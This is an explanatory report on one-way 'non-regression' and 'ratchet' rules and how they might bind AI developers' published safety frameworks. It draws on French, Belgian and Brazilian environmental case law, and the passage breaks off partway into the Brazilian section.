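# Non-regression and ratchet rules for AI companies' safety commitments

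## What one-way rules are and what AI developers have promised

A one-way rule lets the maker of a commitment strengthen it freely but weaken it only under special conditions, or not at all. Such rules exist in environmental law, the law of social rights, the Paris Agreement on climate change and trade treaties. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have published commitments known as safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will then apply. Several developers have loosened their frameworks since 2025, which raises the question of how a one-way rule would affect these commitments.

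Suppose a company promises to test its AI models for dangerous abilities every three months, and a year later wants to test every six months instead. If nothing binds the company, it can change the promise. A one-way rule would let it move to monthly tests without asking anyone, but would make it harder to test less often. Depending on how strict the rule is, the company would need a good reason, a substitute that protects people as well as the dropped tests did, or somebody's permission. The strictest rules would forbid the change.

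### Non-regression, standstill and progression

Non-regression is the principle that nobody may lower an existing level of protection. Environmental lawyers have done the most to develop it, and their versions differ considerably in strength. InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, a glossary entry based on the work of the French lawyer Michel Prieur, counts protective norms among the legal rules that no one can revoke. Under this version, the company in the example could never test less often than quarterly.

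The standstill obligation, the Belgian form of the idea, is softer. It bars significant reductions in protection that lack a reasonable justification. If a company went from testing every 90 days to every 95, the change would probably count as insignificant. A move to half-yearly tests would be significant, but the company could still defend it, for example by showing that the quarterly deadline had forced its staff into shallow testing and that the longer interval allowed for thorough work.

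Progression goes further than either, requiring each new commitment to be stronger than the last. A company that renewed its quarterly promise unchanged would satisfy non-regression but breach a duty of progression. Some writers include a mild version of progression in non-regression itself. Pecchioli (2024), in *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene*, describes a principle that legal guarantees should not diminish over time and should improve where possible. The qualifier "where possible" matters because a company that already tests its models continuously cannot promise a stronger schedule. A strict duty of progression would push it to strengthen some other part of its commitment, whether or not that part needed it.

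### Three meanings of "ratchet"

People often call one-way rules ratchets, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction, but the word has three separate uses in this area.

In trade law, a ratchet clause automatically turns any voluntary opening of a market into a binding obligation. In the example, a company that promised quarterly tests but chose to run them monthly would become bound to monthly tests. Ordinary non-regression may hold the company only to its original promise, leaving it free to return to quarterly tests. In climate diplomacy, "ratchet" usually refers to the Paris Agreement's schedule for progression, under which governments submit a stronger pledge every five years. Economists use "ratchet effect" for the unwelcome tendency to hold back performance because good results raise the next target.

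### Four questions

It is easy to agree that protection should not go backwards and hard to say when it has. Mitchell and Munro, in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, compared versions of the principle across trade, investment and environmental treaties and found the same shortfalls in all of them. Among other things, treaty drafters may leave open how to identify a regression and how to measure it. Anyone who writes or applies a one-way rule has to answer four questions:

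1. What is the baseline?
2. What should one compare with it?
3. What excuses a reduction?
4. Who decides?

The baseline is the earlier level of protection used to judge a change. Suppose a company promised quarterly tests, later raised the promise to monthly, and now wants to go back to quarterly. This is a retreat from its latest promise but not from its original one. If it had only promised quarterly tests but ran them monthly, dropping to quarterly would break no promise, though it would run only a third as many tests. The choice of baseline is also harder when a developer keeps more than one document. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If only the legal document counts as the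 baseline, the company may freely cut those additional practices.

Regression can be judged by whether a particular rule or safeguard has become weaker (a measure-level test) or by whether the protection achieved overall has fallen (an outcome-level test). Rehbinder, in *The Non-Regression Principle under EU and German Water Law 'On the Ground'*, observes that advocates of non-regression have concentrated on legislation, but that the principle also applies to environmental quality as such, since keeping laws intact is not an end in itself. The two tests can give different results. A company that moved from quarterly to half-yearly testing would fail a measure-level test, but it might pass an outcome-level test if it had meanwhile started to monitor every use of its models. A company that kept its quarterly schedule while its models improved twice as fast between tests would pass a measure-level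 test, even though protection might have fallen.

Legal systems differ in what they accept as an excuse for weakening a protection. Hungarian constitutional doctrine, as Sulyok (2023) describes it, forbids the legislature to weaken environmental laws unless doing so is strictly necessary to enforce a competing human right or a constitutional objective, and proportionate to that aim. Saving money on testing would be hard to defend under that standard, but might be easier to defend under a rule that required only a reasonable justification. A company that claims equivalent protection argues that it has no reduction to excuse, because the new safeguard is at least as good as the one it replaced. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a promise of this kind in its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It reserves the right to change the specifics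 of its protections against chemical and biological misuse, but undertakes to keep measures that are equally robust or better.

The last question may matter most, because whoever decides will also settle the hard cases under the other three. Courts often decide in environmental law, while AI companies decide for their own safety frameworks. At Anthropic, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and no regulator or court has to agree.

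### What a safety framework contains

Most safety frameworks rest on a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

His worked example is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able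 to undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy such a model, or even store one. In practice it would probably have to pause earlier, at the first warning signs, since it could not safely keep the finished model.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers these measures. Developers cannot test for it directly, since that could mean having volunteers build a real weapon, so they mostly use easier tasks, such as questions in biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these tasks is presumably far from the threshold. If a model does well, the developer can leave a buffer by adding safeguards at that point, without waiting for proof that it has reached the threshold, which may still be some way off.

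OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

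A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made a broad commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It has since dropped that commitment. Narrower commitments apply only in particular circumstances. Under version 3.4, for example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

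Companies also pause without having promised to. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, although no security incident had forced the delay. Its chief executive disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents the company's recent precautions as voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Earlier, in August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an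 era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident and early evidence about Astra as the background. Both companies delayed their own work, which counts in their favour, but a rule that protects only written promises would not require either of them to pause again.

Finally, escape clauses let a developer relax its commitments in stated circumstances, usually when a rival is careless. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its earlier policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this clause made all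 of the company's commitments conditional in principle, though many readers took the pause commitment to be binding. Escape clauses complicate any one-way rule, because a developer can use one to lower its safeguards without revising its policy.

### How the frameworks spread

The testing organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Williams and Freund note that lawmakers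 in California, New York and the European Union have built regulation on the frameworks. As the compliance deadlines approached, five large developers issued fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these still had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide.

Each company can revise its own framework and expects to. METR counted nine of the twelve frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but all twelve provided for updates. Anthropic and OpenAI both call theirs a "living document". METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, when the current version, 3.4, took effect.

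### The choice at stake

Outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes burdensome. This is a particular problem for pause commitments, which require almost nothing of a company until they apply. A firm promise changes what happens at that point. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment increased the reputational harm it would suffer for deploying a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk.

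Developers still have decent reasons for wanting to revise their commitments. The science of testing models is young, and a safeguard that looks essential this year may be useless by next year. Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Firm promises can also distort judgement. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinously costly safeguard, a company has a motive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer that companies be honest about such constraints rather than make commitments they will not follow in practice.

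A one-way rule would make existing promises firmer, but companies write these promises themselves and would write the next ones knowing about the rule. The obvious response is to under-pledge, or promise less than they expect to achieve, to leave themselves room later. A company that plans to test every quarter might promise to test yearly, or "regularly". Vagueness is already common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague to show whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Many current promises therefore contain little that a rule against weakening could protect, and the rule could give companies another reason to keep them vague.

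## France: courts review weaker rules on wetlands and pesticides

French judges can cancel a new environmental rule if they find that it weakens existing protections. Parliament added this principle, known as non-regression, to the Environment Code in a biodiversity law of 8 August 2016. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, applies it to ministers' regulations. The Constitutional Council reviews laws passed by Parliament, which it tests against the constitution. Recent rulings on wetlands and pesticides suggest that ministers have much less room to weaken protections than Parliament does.

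### The principle and whom it binds

Article L. 110-1, II, 9° of the Code, as the Conseil d'État (2019) quoted it, says that the environmental protection provided by laws and regulations may undergo "only constant improvement, taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge". In practice the court treats this as a ban on reducing protection, although read literally it is a duty to keep improving it.

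The qualifier about knowledge ties the level of protection to current science. If research showed that a rule protected nothing, the government could drop it without lowering protection. Research can also weaken the government's case by showing that something it wants to exempt is valuable. The qualifier does not mention cost, competition or paperwork, so it gives a minister no basis for relaxing a rule just because farmers find it expensive.

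The principle binds decrees and ministerial orders. Parliament is freer, because the Code lists non-regression among principles that guide policy only within the framework of the laws that define their scope. *Environment*, the Conseil d'État's English summary of its wetlands ruling, describes the principle as one that only another law can override. Parliament created it by ordinary law, so a later Parliament can depart from it by passing another. A government can therefore still weaken a protection, but it must first win a public vote in Parliament. The board of an AI company would be in Parliament's position if it could rewrite both the safety framework and any rule about changing it.

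### Artificial lakes in small wetlands

On 2 March 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026), ruling on three joined cases (nos 497009, 497839 and 497885), annulled an order that had made it easier to create artificial lakes in wetlands. People build such lakes for fishing, farming or recreation. Under an order of June 2021, a new lake in a wetland had to form part of the wetland's restoration or meet three conditions:

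- The lake served a major public interest, or its benefits for health, safety or sustainable development outweighed those of preserving the wetland.
- No other feasible and affordable way of achieving the same aims was substantially better for the environment.
- The project included effective measures to reduce and offset the damage.

In July 2024 the ecology minister limited these conditions to lakes that would cover at least one hectare of wetland. Several nature groups, including France Nature Environnement and the League for the Protection of Birds, asked the court to annul the change.

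The judges first found that the exemption was likely to cover a large share of new projects, because most French lakes in the ministry's own inventory have a total area of less than one hectare. Flooding even part of a wetland can alter how it functions. The ministry did not dispute that small wetlands shelter wildlife, filter water and store carbon, or that 41% of the country's flagship wetland sites had deteriorated between 2010 and 2020. It was enough that the order removed a safeguard from many projects that could do harm, and nobody had to prove that a particular marsh had disappeared because of it.

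The ministry argued that other rules gave wetlands ample protection. Lakes of between 0.1 and 3 hectares still required a declaration, and prefects, who represent the state locally, can oppose a lake that requires a declaration or permit, or attach conditions to it. The ministry also pointed to local water-management plans, special zones for important wetlands, and Natura 2000, the European network of protected sites.

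The Conseil d'État rejected this defence because the other regimes did not cover all the wetlands that the order affected, and because they were already in force when the minister adopted the three conditions in 2021. The second reason would hold even if the older regimes covered every affected wetland, since the 2021 conditions added to their protection and removing those conditions reduced the total. For the same reason, an AI developer could not justify dropping a safety test by pointing to monitoring it was already doing when it promised to run the test.

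The state could have saved its order by showing either that, on the available scientific knowledge, the relaxation would not harm environmental protection, or that other provisions offered protection equivalent to the three conditions. It did neither, and the court annulled the order. In effect, once the challengers had made a reduction in protection look likely, the government had to produce the evidence. The decision contains no exception allowing a good economic reason to excuse a real loss of protection.

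The baseline in this case was an order only three years old. The ministry had added the conditions itself but could not remove them the same way. One-way rules might therefore make a cautious official reluctant to try a new safeguard at all, although we cannot tell from one lawsuit whether French officials have become more reluctant. The groups also waited about eighteen months for a ruling after filing their cases in August and September 2024. An AI developer may release several models in that time.

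### A decree that survived

Non-regression challenges sometimes fail. In December 2017 a government decree began a two-year experiment that let prefects in certain parts of France waive national regulations in seven fields, one of which covered environment, agriculture and forests. Friends of the Earth France argued that the decree breached non-regression, but the Conseil d'État rejected the claim in June 2019.

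Prefects could use the decree only for individual decisions, and apart from the rules on public subsidies, they could waive only requirements of form and procedure. Each waiver needed a general-interest reason and local circumstances to justify it, and the prefect had to publish the reasons. These limits helped the decree survive a separate argument about constitutional experiments. On non-regression, the court answered briefly that the decree did not allow prefects to waive regulations meant to uphold principles laid down in law, which include non-regression.

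The government won because the court read the decree as leaving the non-regression principle intact. The judges did not find that any waiver was harmless, or that something equivalent had replaced the waived rules. Under their reading, a prefect who used the power to lower environmental protection could still be challenged. A general power to make exceptions can evidently coexist with non-regression, but someone has to check the individual exceptions, so the duty to publish reasons matters.

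### Three attempts to reopen a pesticide ban

The 2016 biodiversity law also banned neonicotinoids, insecticides that act on the central nervous system, starting in September 2018. They spread through the whole plant and can persist in the environment for years, harming pollinators and birds. In 2018 Parliament extended the ban to substances that work in the same way. It has since voted three times to allow exemptions.

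Because each exemption came from a law, the statutory principle could not block it. Opponents turned to the Environmental Charter, which has constitutional rank. Article 1 gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. The Conseil d'État's *Proposition de loi visant à atténuer une surtransposition* (2026), an advisory opinion on a Senate bill, sets out how the Constitutional Council applies this right. Parliament may amend or repeal earlier laws but may not deprive the right of legal guarantees. Any limit on the right must meet a constitutional requirement or serve the general interest, and be proportionate to its aim.

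The original ban allowed exemptions until July 2020. In December 2020 Parliament passed a law allowing them again until 1 July 2023, for treated seeds only, and the Constitutional Council upheld it. Ministers granted exemptions under this law in 2021 and 2022, both times for sugar beet, which aphids infect with a disease called beet yellows.

In May 2023 the Conseil d'État, sitting as a court, annulled both exemptions because the European Union had expressly banned outdoor use of the two chemicals. European law gave a protection that French constitutional review had not, but the ruling came after the 2021 and 2022 growing seasons.

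**The 2025 law.** Parliament then tried to allow much broader exemptions, which the government could have granted whenever a serious threat compromised agricultural production. Two million people signed a petition against the law, and the Constitutional Council struck the exemption down on 7 August 2025. The Corte costituzionale's *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2025-891 DC del 7 agosto 2025* (2025), a summary by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, records that the Council accepted Parliament's aim of protecting threatened crops and shielding French farmers from unequal competition within Europe. But the Council objected that any crop could qualify, including crops under no particular threat, and that exemptions did not have to be temporary. The law also failed to regulate how farmers would use the products.

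In the same decision, the Council upheld a narrower relaxation, on condition that opponents could still contest the public interest of a particular project. Parliament had introduced a presumption that certain water-storage works with a mainly agricultural purpose, in areas with a lasting shortage of water, serve a major public interest. This makes them easier to authorise.

In January 2026 five senators proposed a narrower pesticide bill, and the Senate's president asked the Conseil d'État for its opinion. The bill named the crops and chemicals and limited each exemption to one or three years, without renewal. The Conseil acknowledged that these restrictions set the bill apart from the 2025 law, but found that it set no deadline for granting exemptions, as the 2020 law had. A government could therefore hold the power in reserve indefinitely.

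They also noticed that the ban on renewal could backfire, because a government that ended an exemption after a mild year could not bring it back if the pests returned. The advisers recommended that the power itself expire after three years, and suggested one-year exemptions, renewable twice. They wanted a scientific assessment before any exemption, and wanted exemptions allowed only if they created no significant health risk and no serious, irreversible environmental damage. They doubted the case for cherries in particular, since researchers had found that neonicotinoids worked less well against cherry pests than products already on sale.

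**The August 2026 law.** Parliament added a new version to a government bill on agriculture. According to the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), it covers sugar beet, cherries, apples and hazelnuts. The agriculture minister can ask Anses, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, whether the conditions for an exemption are met. If Anses finds they are not, the ban stays. Otherwise, growers can apply for a one-year exemption, renewable at most twice.

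Notre Affaire à Tous' *Contribution extérieure* (2026), a submission by environmental and animal-protection groups opposed to the law, lists exemptions for flupyradifurone on beet seed, cherries and apples, and for acetamiprid on hazelnuts. The groups told the Constitutional Council that the exemptions served no general interest and were manifestly disproportionate.

The Council upheld them on 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-914 DC. In the passages quoted in LCP's *Acétamipride*, the Council acknowledged that both chemicals affect biodiversity, water and soil and create risks to human health. It nevertheless accepted Parliament's aim, with two reservations, or conditions on how the authorities may apply the law. According to Jeunes Agriculteurs' *Loi d'urgence agricole* (2026), a statement by two farm unions, silence from Anses cannot count as approval, and the agency may restrict the area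 in which an exemption applies. The unions welcomed the ruling but questioned both reservations.

| | 2020 law | 2025 law | August 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Treated seeds; ministers used it for sugar beet | Any crop | Sugar beet, cherries, apples, hazelnuts |
| Time limit | No exemptions after 1 July 2023 | None required | One year, renewable at most twice |
| Who judges the need | Ministers | The government | Anses, at the agriculture minister's request |
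| Result | Upheld | Struck down | Upheld with two reservations |

In both its 2025 and 2026 rulings, the Council described Parliament's aim in almost identical words and recognised that the chemicals do harm, so the different outcomes must come from the design of the exemptions. The two laws that passed review had a time limit and a restricted scope, and the one that failed had neither. It is harder to tell which feature mattered most, because Parliament changed the crops, the duration and the role of Anses all at once in 2026. An AI developer could still borrow the general design for an escape clause by stating which commitments it may relax and for how long, and by having an outside body confirm the grounds first.

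### Two different standards

The pesticide rulings rest on the Environmental Charter, not on the statutory principle of non-regression that defeated the wetlands order. The members of Parliament who challenged the 2025 law had asked the Constitutional Council to recognise non-regression as a constitutional principle. As the Corte costituzionale notes, the Council struck down the exemption under Article 1 of the Charter and did not rule on the remaining complaints. France therefore still has no constitutional ruling that forbids Parliament from lowering environmental protection as such.

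The two standards also allow different justifications. The ecology minister had to preserve the existing level of protection, and so could defend a weaker rule only by showing that it did no harm or that equivalent protection had replaced what it removed. Parliament could openly accept some harm to help beet and hazelnut growers, as long as it kept the exemption narrow and temporary.

According to the Ministère de l'Agriculture, the August 2026 law also simplifies the technical rules for lakes of less than one hectare in wetlands, the same size of lake for which the minister tried to relax the rules in 2024. If the simpler rules leave out the three conditions of 2021, Parliament will have authorised the change that the court refused the minister five months before the law.

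## Belgium: the postponed low-emission zone in Brussels

In Belgium the rule against going backwards comes from the constitution, so it binds parliaments as well as ministers. In 2025 the Constitutional Court used it to stop the Brussels regional parliament from delaying a ban on older cars by two years. The regional government then kept the ban but issued no fines for the newly banned cars until July 2026, and it now plans to sell their owners an annual pass.

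### The standstill test

Article 23 of the Belgian constitution gives everyone the right to a life in keeping with human dignity. It requires legislatures to guarantee the rights needed for such a life, including the protection of health and of a healthy environment, but does not specify what those rights involve. The Constitutional Court has derived from this article the standstill obligation, which prohibits significant reductions in protection without reasonable justification. In the Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 174/2025* (2025), which decided the Brussels case, the judges measured any reduction against the protection that existing legislation offers.

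The Court first compares the protection before and after the change and asks whether the reduction is significant. If it is, the Court examines the reasons for it, whether evidence supports them, and whether the loss is proportionate to the aim. Misonne (2026), in *Les arrêts de la Cour constitutionnelle sur la zone de basses émissions*, counts three steps rather than two, because the Court must find that protection has fallen before it can ask by how much. The Brussels parliament's main defence was that protection had not fallen.

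This test is less strict than the rule the French ministry faced over wetlands, because a good enough reason can justify a real loss of protection. It also applies more broadly, because a Belgian parliament cannot override it with an ordinary law.

### The timetable and the attempt to postpone it

Brussels created its low-emission zone in 2018. The zone covers almost the whole region, and access depends on a vehicle's Euro standard, the European emissions class of its engine. A government order of January 2018 set five stages, the last starting in 2025. An order of June 2022 set more detailed criteria for 2025, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2036, so car owners had years of notice.

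The 2025 stage banned Euro 5 diesel vehicles, registered between 2011 and August 2015, and Euro 2 petrol vehicles, registered between 1997 and 2000. These vehicles made up less than a tenth of the Brussels car fleet but produced 40% of its nitrogen emissions, according to The Brussels Times' *Postponing Brussels LEZ violates environmental 'standstill principle,' says Council of State*.

In October 2024 the regional parliament passed an ordinance, or regional law, intended to postpone this stage until January 2027. Because of a drafting mistake, the ordinance did not change which vehicles could enter the zone, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2025. The administration nevertheless acted as though parliament had postponed it. In March 2025 parliament corrected the mistake with a second ordinance, which applied retroactively from 1 January and let the affected vehicles in until the end of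 2026.

Four associations, including the League for Human Rights and the air-quality group Les Chercheurs d'Air, and several individuals challenged the second ordinance in May 2025. They asked the Court to suspend it while the case was pending, which required them to show a serious legal argument and a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. One of the applicants was a child with chronic asthma and allergies. The judges accepted that even a two-year delay could gravely worsen the health of a child already affected by air pollution, according to the Cour constitutionnelle's *La Cour suspend l'ordonnance bruxelloise* (2025).

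The Court suspended the ordinance on 11 September 2025 (ruling 115/2025) and annulled it on 11 December (ruling 174/2025). The applicants got an interim order in under four months, far sooner than in the French wetlands case. Anyone designing a review of AI safety commitments might want to include a similar power of interim suspension.

### Why a two-year delay was significant

The Court took its pollution figures from the Brussels authorities' own evaluation report on the zone for 2023. Between 2018 and the end of 2023, the timetable had helped to reduce:

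- emissions of nitrogen oxides by 36%
- emissions of black carbon, or soot, by 65%
- concentrations of nitrogen dioxide near the busiest roads by 30%

The evaluation also cited a forecast that the effect between 2022 and 2025 would be greatest on busy roads. The postponement readmitted vehicles up to 28 years old, and the oldest vehicles pollute the most. The judges concluded that the reduction was significant, especially because a review by Sciensano, a public health institute, had found many studies of how air pollution harms children.

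These figures describe what the earlier stages had achieved. Nobody had measured the effect of two more years of Euro 5 diesels, and the Court did not require anyone to. The Court inferred the loss from the zone's record, which is reasonable for a measure with six years of data but would be harder for an untried safeguard.

The parliament had argued that the overall result was still good because all the earlier bans remained, Brussels met the European limits then in force, and drivers were replacing their old cars anyway. This defence failed because the Court compared the postponement with the law as it stood, under which the worst vehicles would have been off the roads. The ordinance could therefore be a regression even while air quality improved, if the air would have improved faster without it.

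### The parliament's reasons

The parliament justified its second ordinance only with the reasons it had given in October 2024. Its main argument was that poorer households owned most of the older vehicles and could least afford to replace them.

The Cour constitutionnelle found no evidence for this. The parliament had estimated that the ban affected about 35,000 cars but had not shown who owned them, and a report by the region's own health observatory seemed to contradict the parliament's claim. It also had not shown that a second-hand car a few years newer was unaffordable for people who could have planned the purchase since 2018. Drivers who depended on their cars could already apply for exemptions or buy day passes.

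The judges also pointed out that poorer residents are the most vulnerable to air pollution. A general postponement would harm them by letting many people who needed no help keep polluting. A study by the regional transport administration had recommended specific arrangements and identified a possible target group, the 5.7% of Brussels households that own a car and live in deprivation. Misonne considers the lack of targeting the ordinance's fundamental problem. A delay for that group alone would presumably have had a much better chance in court.

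The economic argument concerned home carers, delivery drivers and tradespeople, who need a vehicle for work. The Court replied that the self-employed receive tax incentives for buying newer vehicles. It also rejected a general reference to the pandemic, the energy crisis and inflation as a justification. The parliament also argued that a gentler timetable would preserve public support for environmental policy, but in the Court's view public support could not justify infringing the rights of one part of the population.

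Finally, the parliament wanted to align with the other two regions. Flanders had postponed its next stage and Wallonia had repealed its zone, and the parliament feared that stricter rules might isolate Brussels economically. The Court answered that Brussels has particularly dense traffic and no duty to coordinate with its neighbours on this matter. It also found that the parliament had not shown that isolation would follow, or that the region's many commuters drove the affected vehicles.

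AI developers similarly argue that they cannot keep strict safeguards while their rivals go without them. Their argument is somewhat better than the Brussels one, because a developer's restraint may protect few people if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, whereas Brussels residents breathe cleaner air whatever Flanders does. The ruling still suggests that an outside reviewer should ask for evidence of the competitive harm.

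The Court said it had no power to require studies or consultations before a parliament legislates, though it could take them into account. In practice, the parliament lost because it lacked evidence, much as the French ministry did.

### Protections that have not yet started

The parliament argued that the March 2025 ordinance should be compared with the rules that applied until the end of 2024, which permitted exactly the same vehicles. The authorities had never applied the stricter stage, so in the parliament's view residents had lost nothing.

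The Court rejected this on narrow grounds. The stage had legally entered into force on 1 January 2025, because the clear text of a law prevails over what its drafters said they meant. Drivers had a grace period before any fine, but a temporary concession of that kind did not cancel the protection. The parliament lost this point because it had drafted the October 2024 ordinance badly. A properly drafted ordinance would have postponed the stage before it began, and the Court did not have to decide whether that would also have been a regression.

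Belgium's Council of State, which advises legislatures on draft laws, had already gone further in an opinion of February 2025. It counted the whole timetable, including criteria that would grow stricter until 2035, as the existing level of protection. On that basis, postponing the 2025 restrictions reduced protection even if judged as of October 2024, before they applied.

The choice between these baselines determines whether a non-regression rule protects promises that have not yet taken effect. Suppose an AI company announces in 2026 that outside auditors will check its models from 2028, then withdraws the plan in 2027. If only safeguards already in operation count, the company has weakened nothing, and it can cancel any such promise until the day before it takes effect. The associations made the same objection in the Brussels case, arguing that on the parliament's reasoning even abolishing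 the timetable's final goal could never be a regression. On the Council of State's reasoning, the AI company has reduced protection and must justify the change if it is significant.

The parliament replied that a government must be able to slow down a timetable it has set. The standstill test allows this if there is a reasonable justification. A more serious worry is that governments and companies will stop publishing long timetables if they cannot easily withdraw them.

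The Court showed some sympathy for the broader view. It described the timetable as a continuous, long-term effort that took future generations into account, and Misonne lists the importance of the emissions trajectory among the themes of the rulings. But the Court's finding that protection had fallen rests on the stage's entry into force.

In an earlier case, ruling 189/2005, the Court had accepted a plan that shrank the noise zones around Liège-Bierset airport. According to the Brussels parliament, the Court found no regression because the noise scheme could eventually restore the protection originally planned. The associations countered that the judges had relied on compensating measures and serious studies, both of which Brussels lacked, though the parliament denied that compensation had been decisive. The two rulings are easy to reconcile if the associations are right, but harder if the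 parliament is, since the Brussels postponement also had an end date.

Flanders raises the question of future protections more directly. Its government had planned to ban the same two classes of car from Antwerp and Ghent in 2026, but suspended that step in September 2025 and then dropped it for good. Since the ban had not taken effect, a challenger would probably need the Council of State's broader baseline. No court had ruled on the decision when newmobility.news published *Flemish government scraps stricter low-emission zones*. Instead of the ban, Flanders intends to evaluate its air quality every two years from 2027 and to take further measures if it needs them to meet European standards.

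### A ban without fines

The Brussels region applied the restored ban from 1 January 2026. Drivers received a warning for a first offence and risked a €350 fine for another offence three months later, so the first fines were due in April. In late March the finance minister, Dirk De Smedt, announced that the fines would not go out then. The Brussels Times' *Brussels Government U-turns on fines* (2026) reported that the government had decided to keep the timetable and change the penalties. Groen, a green party that opposed the postponement, had suggested a year earlier that deferring fines would be better than changing the rules.

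The government then set the starting date at 7 June, and later at 1 July. *Still no LEZ fines in Brussels*, from newmobility.news, reported that the groups that had won in court were expected to sue again over what they called a "disguised suspension" of the law. Lawyers also saw unequal treatment of people who had paid to comply. A second standstill claim would be less straightforward than the first, because the test concerns the protection that legislation offers, and the legislation had not changed. An AI company could exploit the same gap by leaving its safety framework unchanged but not running the tests the framework describes.

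Drivers still seem to have taken the ban fairly seriously. In May 2026, before any fines, only 2.9% of cars on Brussels roads on an average day broke the rules, according to newmobility.news' *Despite stricter LEZ, still 2,200 old diesel cars registered in Brussels* (2026). Some owners had prepared for the ban, but diesel cars were also disappearing from the market for other reasons.

Fines began on 1 July in a milder form. Owners of cars banned in earlier stages can receive a €350 fine every three months, but owners of the newly banned cars can receive only one every twelve months, according to *The LEZ in Brussels* on the zone's official website, lez.brussels. A persistent offender with a newly banned car therefore pays at most €350 a year instead of €1,400. By early September the region had issued 1,890 of the new fines, as Scheir (2026) reported in *Flinke rekening*. In November De Smedt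 disclosed that Brussels had fined no foreign-registered vehicles under the zone's rules in 2025 or 2026, which he blamed on problems with exchanging data and recovering money abroad (The Brussels Times, *Brussels issued no low-emission fines to foreign plates in 2025 and 2026*, 2026).

The government wants to replace this arrangement with a paid pass from January 2027. For €350 a year, or €200 for Brussels residents, owners of the newly banned cars could keep driving them for up to five consecutive years. In September 2026 the environment secretary, Ans Persoons, said that the Council of State thought such a balance between clean air and social concerns was possible but wanted the government to explain its choices better and more objectively (The Brussels Times, *Council of State demands stronger justification for pass*, 2026). The government will have to produce the kind of evidence parliament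 lacked in 2025. A driver who bought the pass every year from 2027 could use a banned car until the end of 2031, five years after the annulled postponement would have expired.

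## Latin America: Brazil's coastal protections and regional environmental law

Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) derives the principle of non-regression from Article 225 of the constitution, which gives everyone the right to an ecologically balanced environment and obliges the state to preserve it for future generations. The constitution itself does not mention non-regression. In 2020 the Court used the principle to restore national rules on mangroves and coastal dunes, a month after a government council voted to repeal them. It has been more lenient with Congress, and it has yet to decide whether a 2025 law loosened environmental licensing too much.

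### What the council repealed

The National Environment Council, or Conama, sets detailed standards under Brazil's environmental laws. On 28 September 2020, with the environment minister Ricardo Salles in the chair, it repealed three resolutions:

- Resolution 284 of 2001 set licensing rules for irrigation projects.
- Resolution 302 of 2002 defined protected strips around artificial reservoirs and how people could use them.
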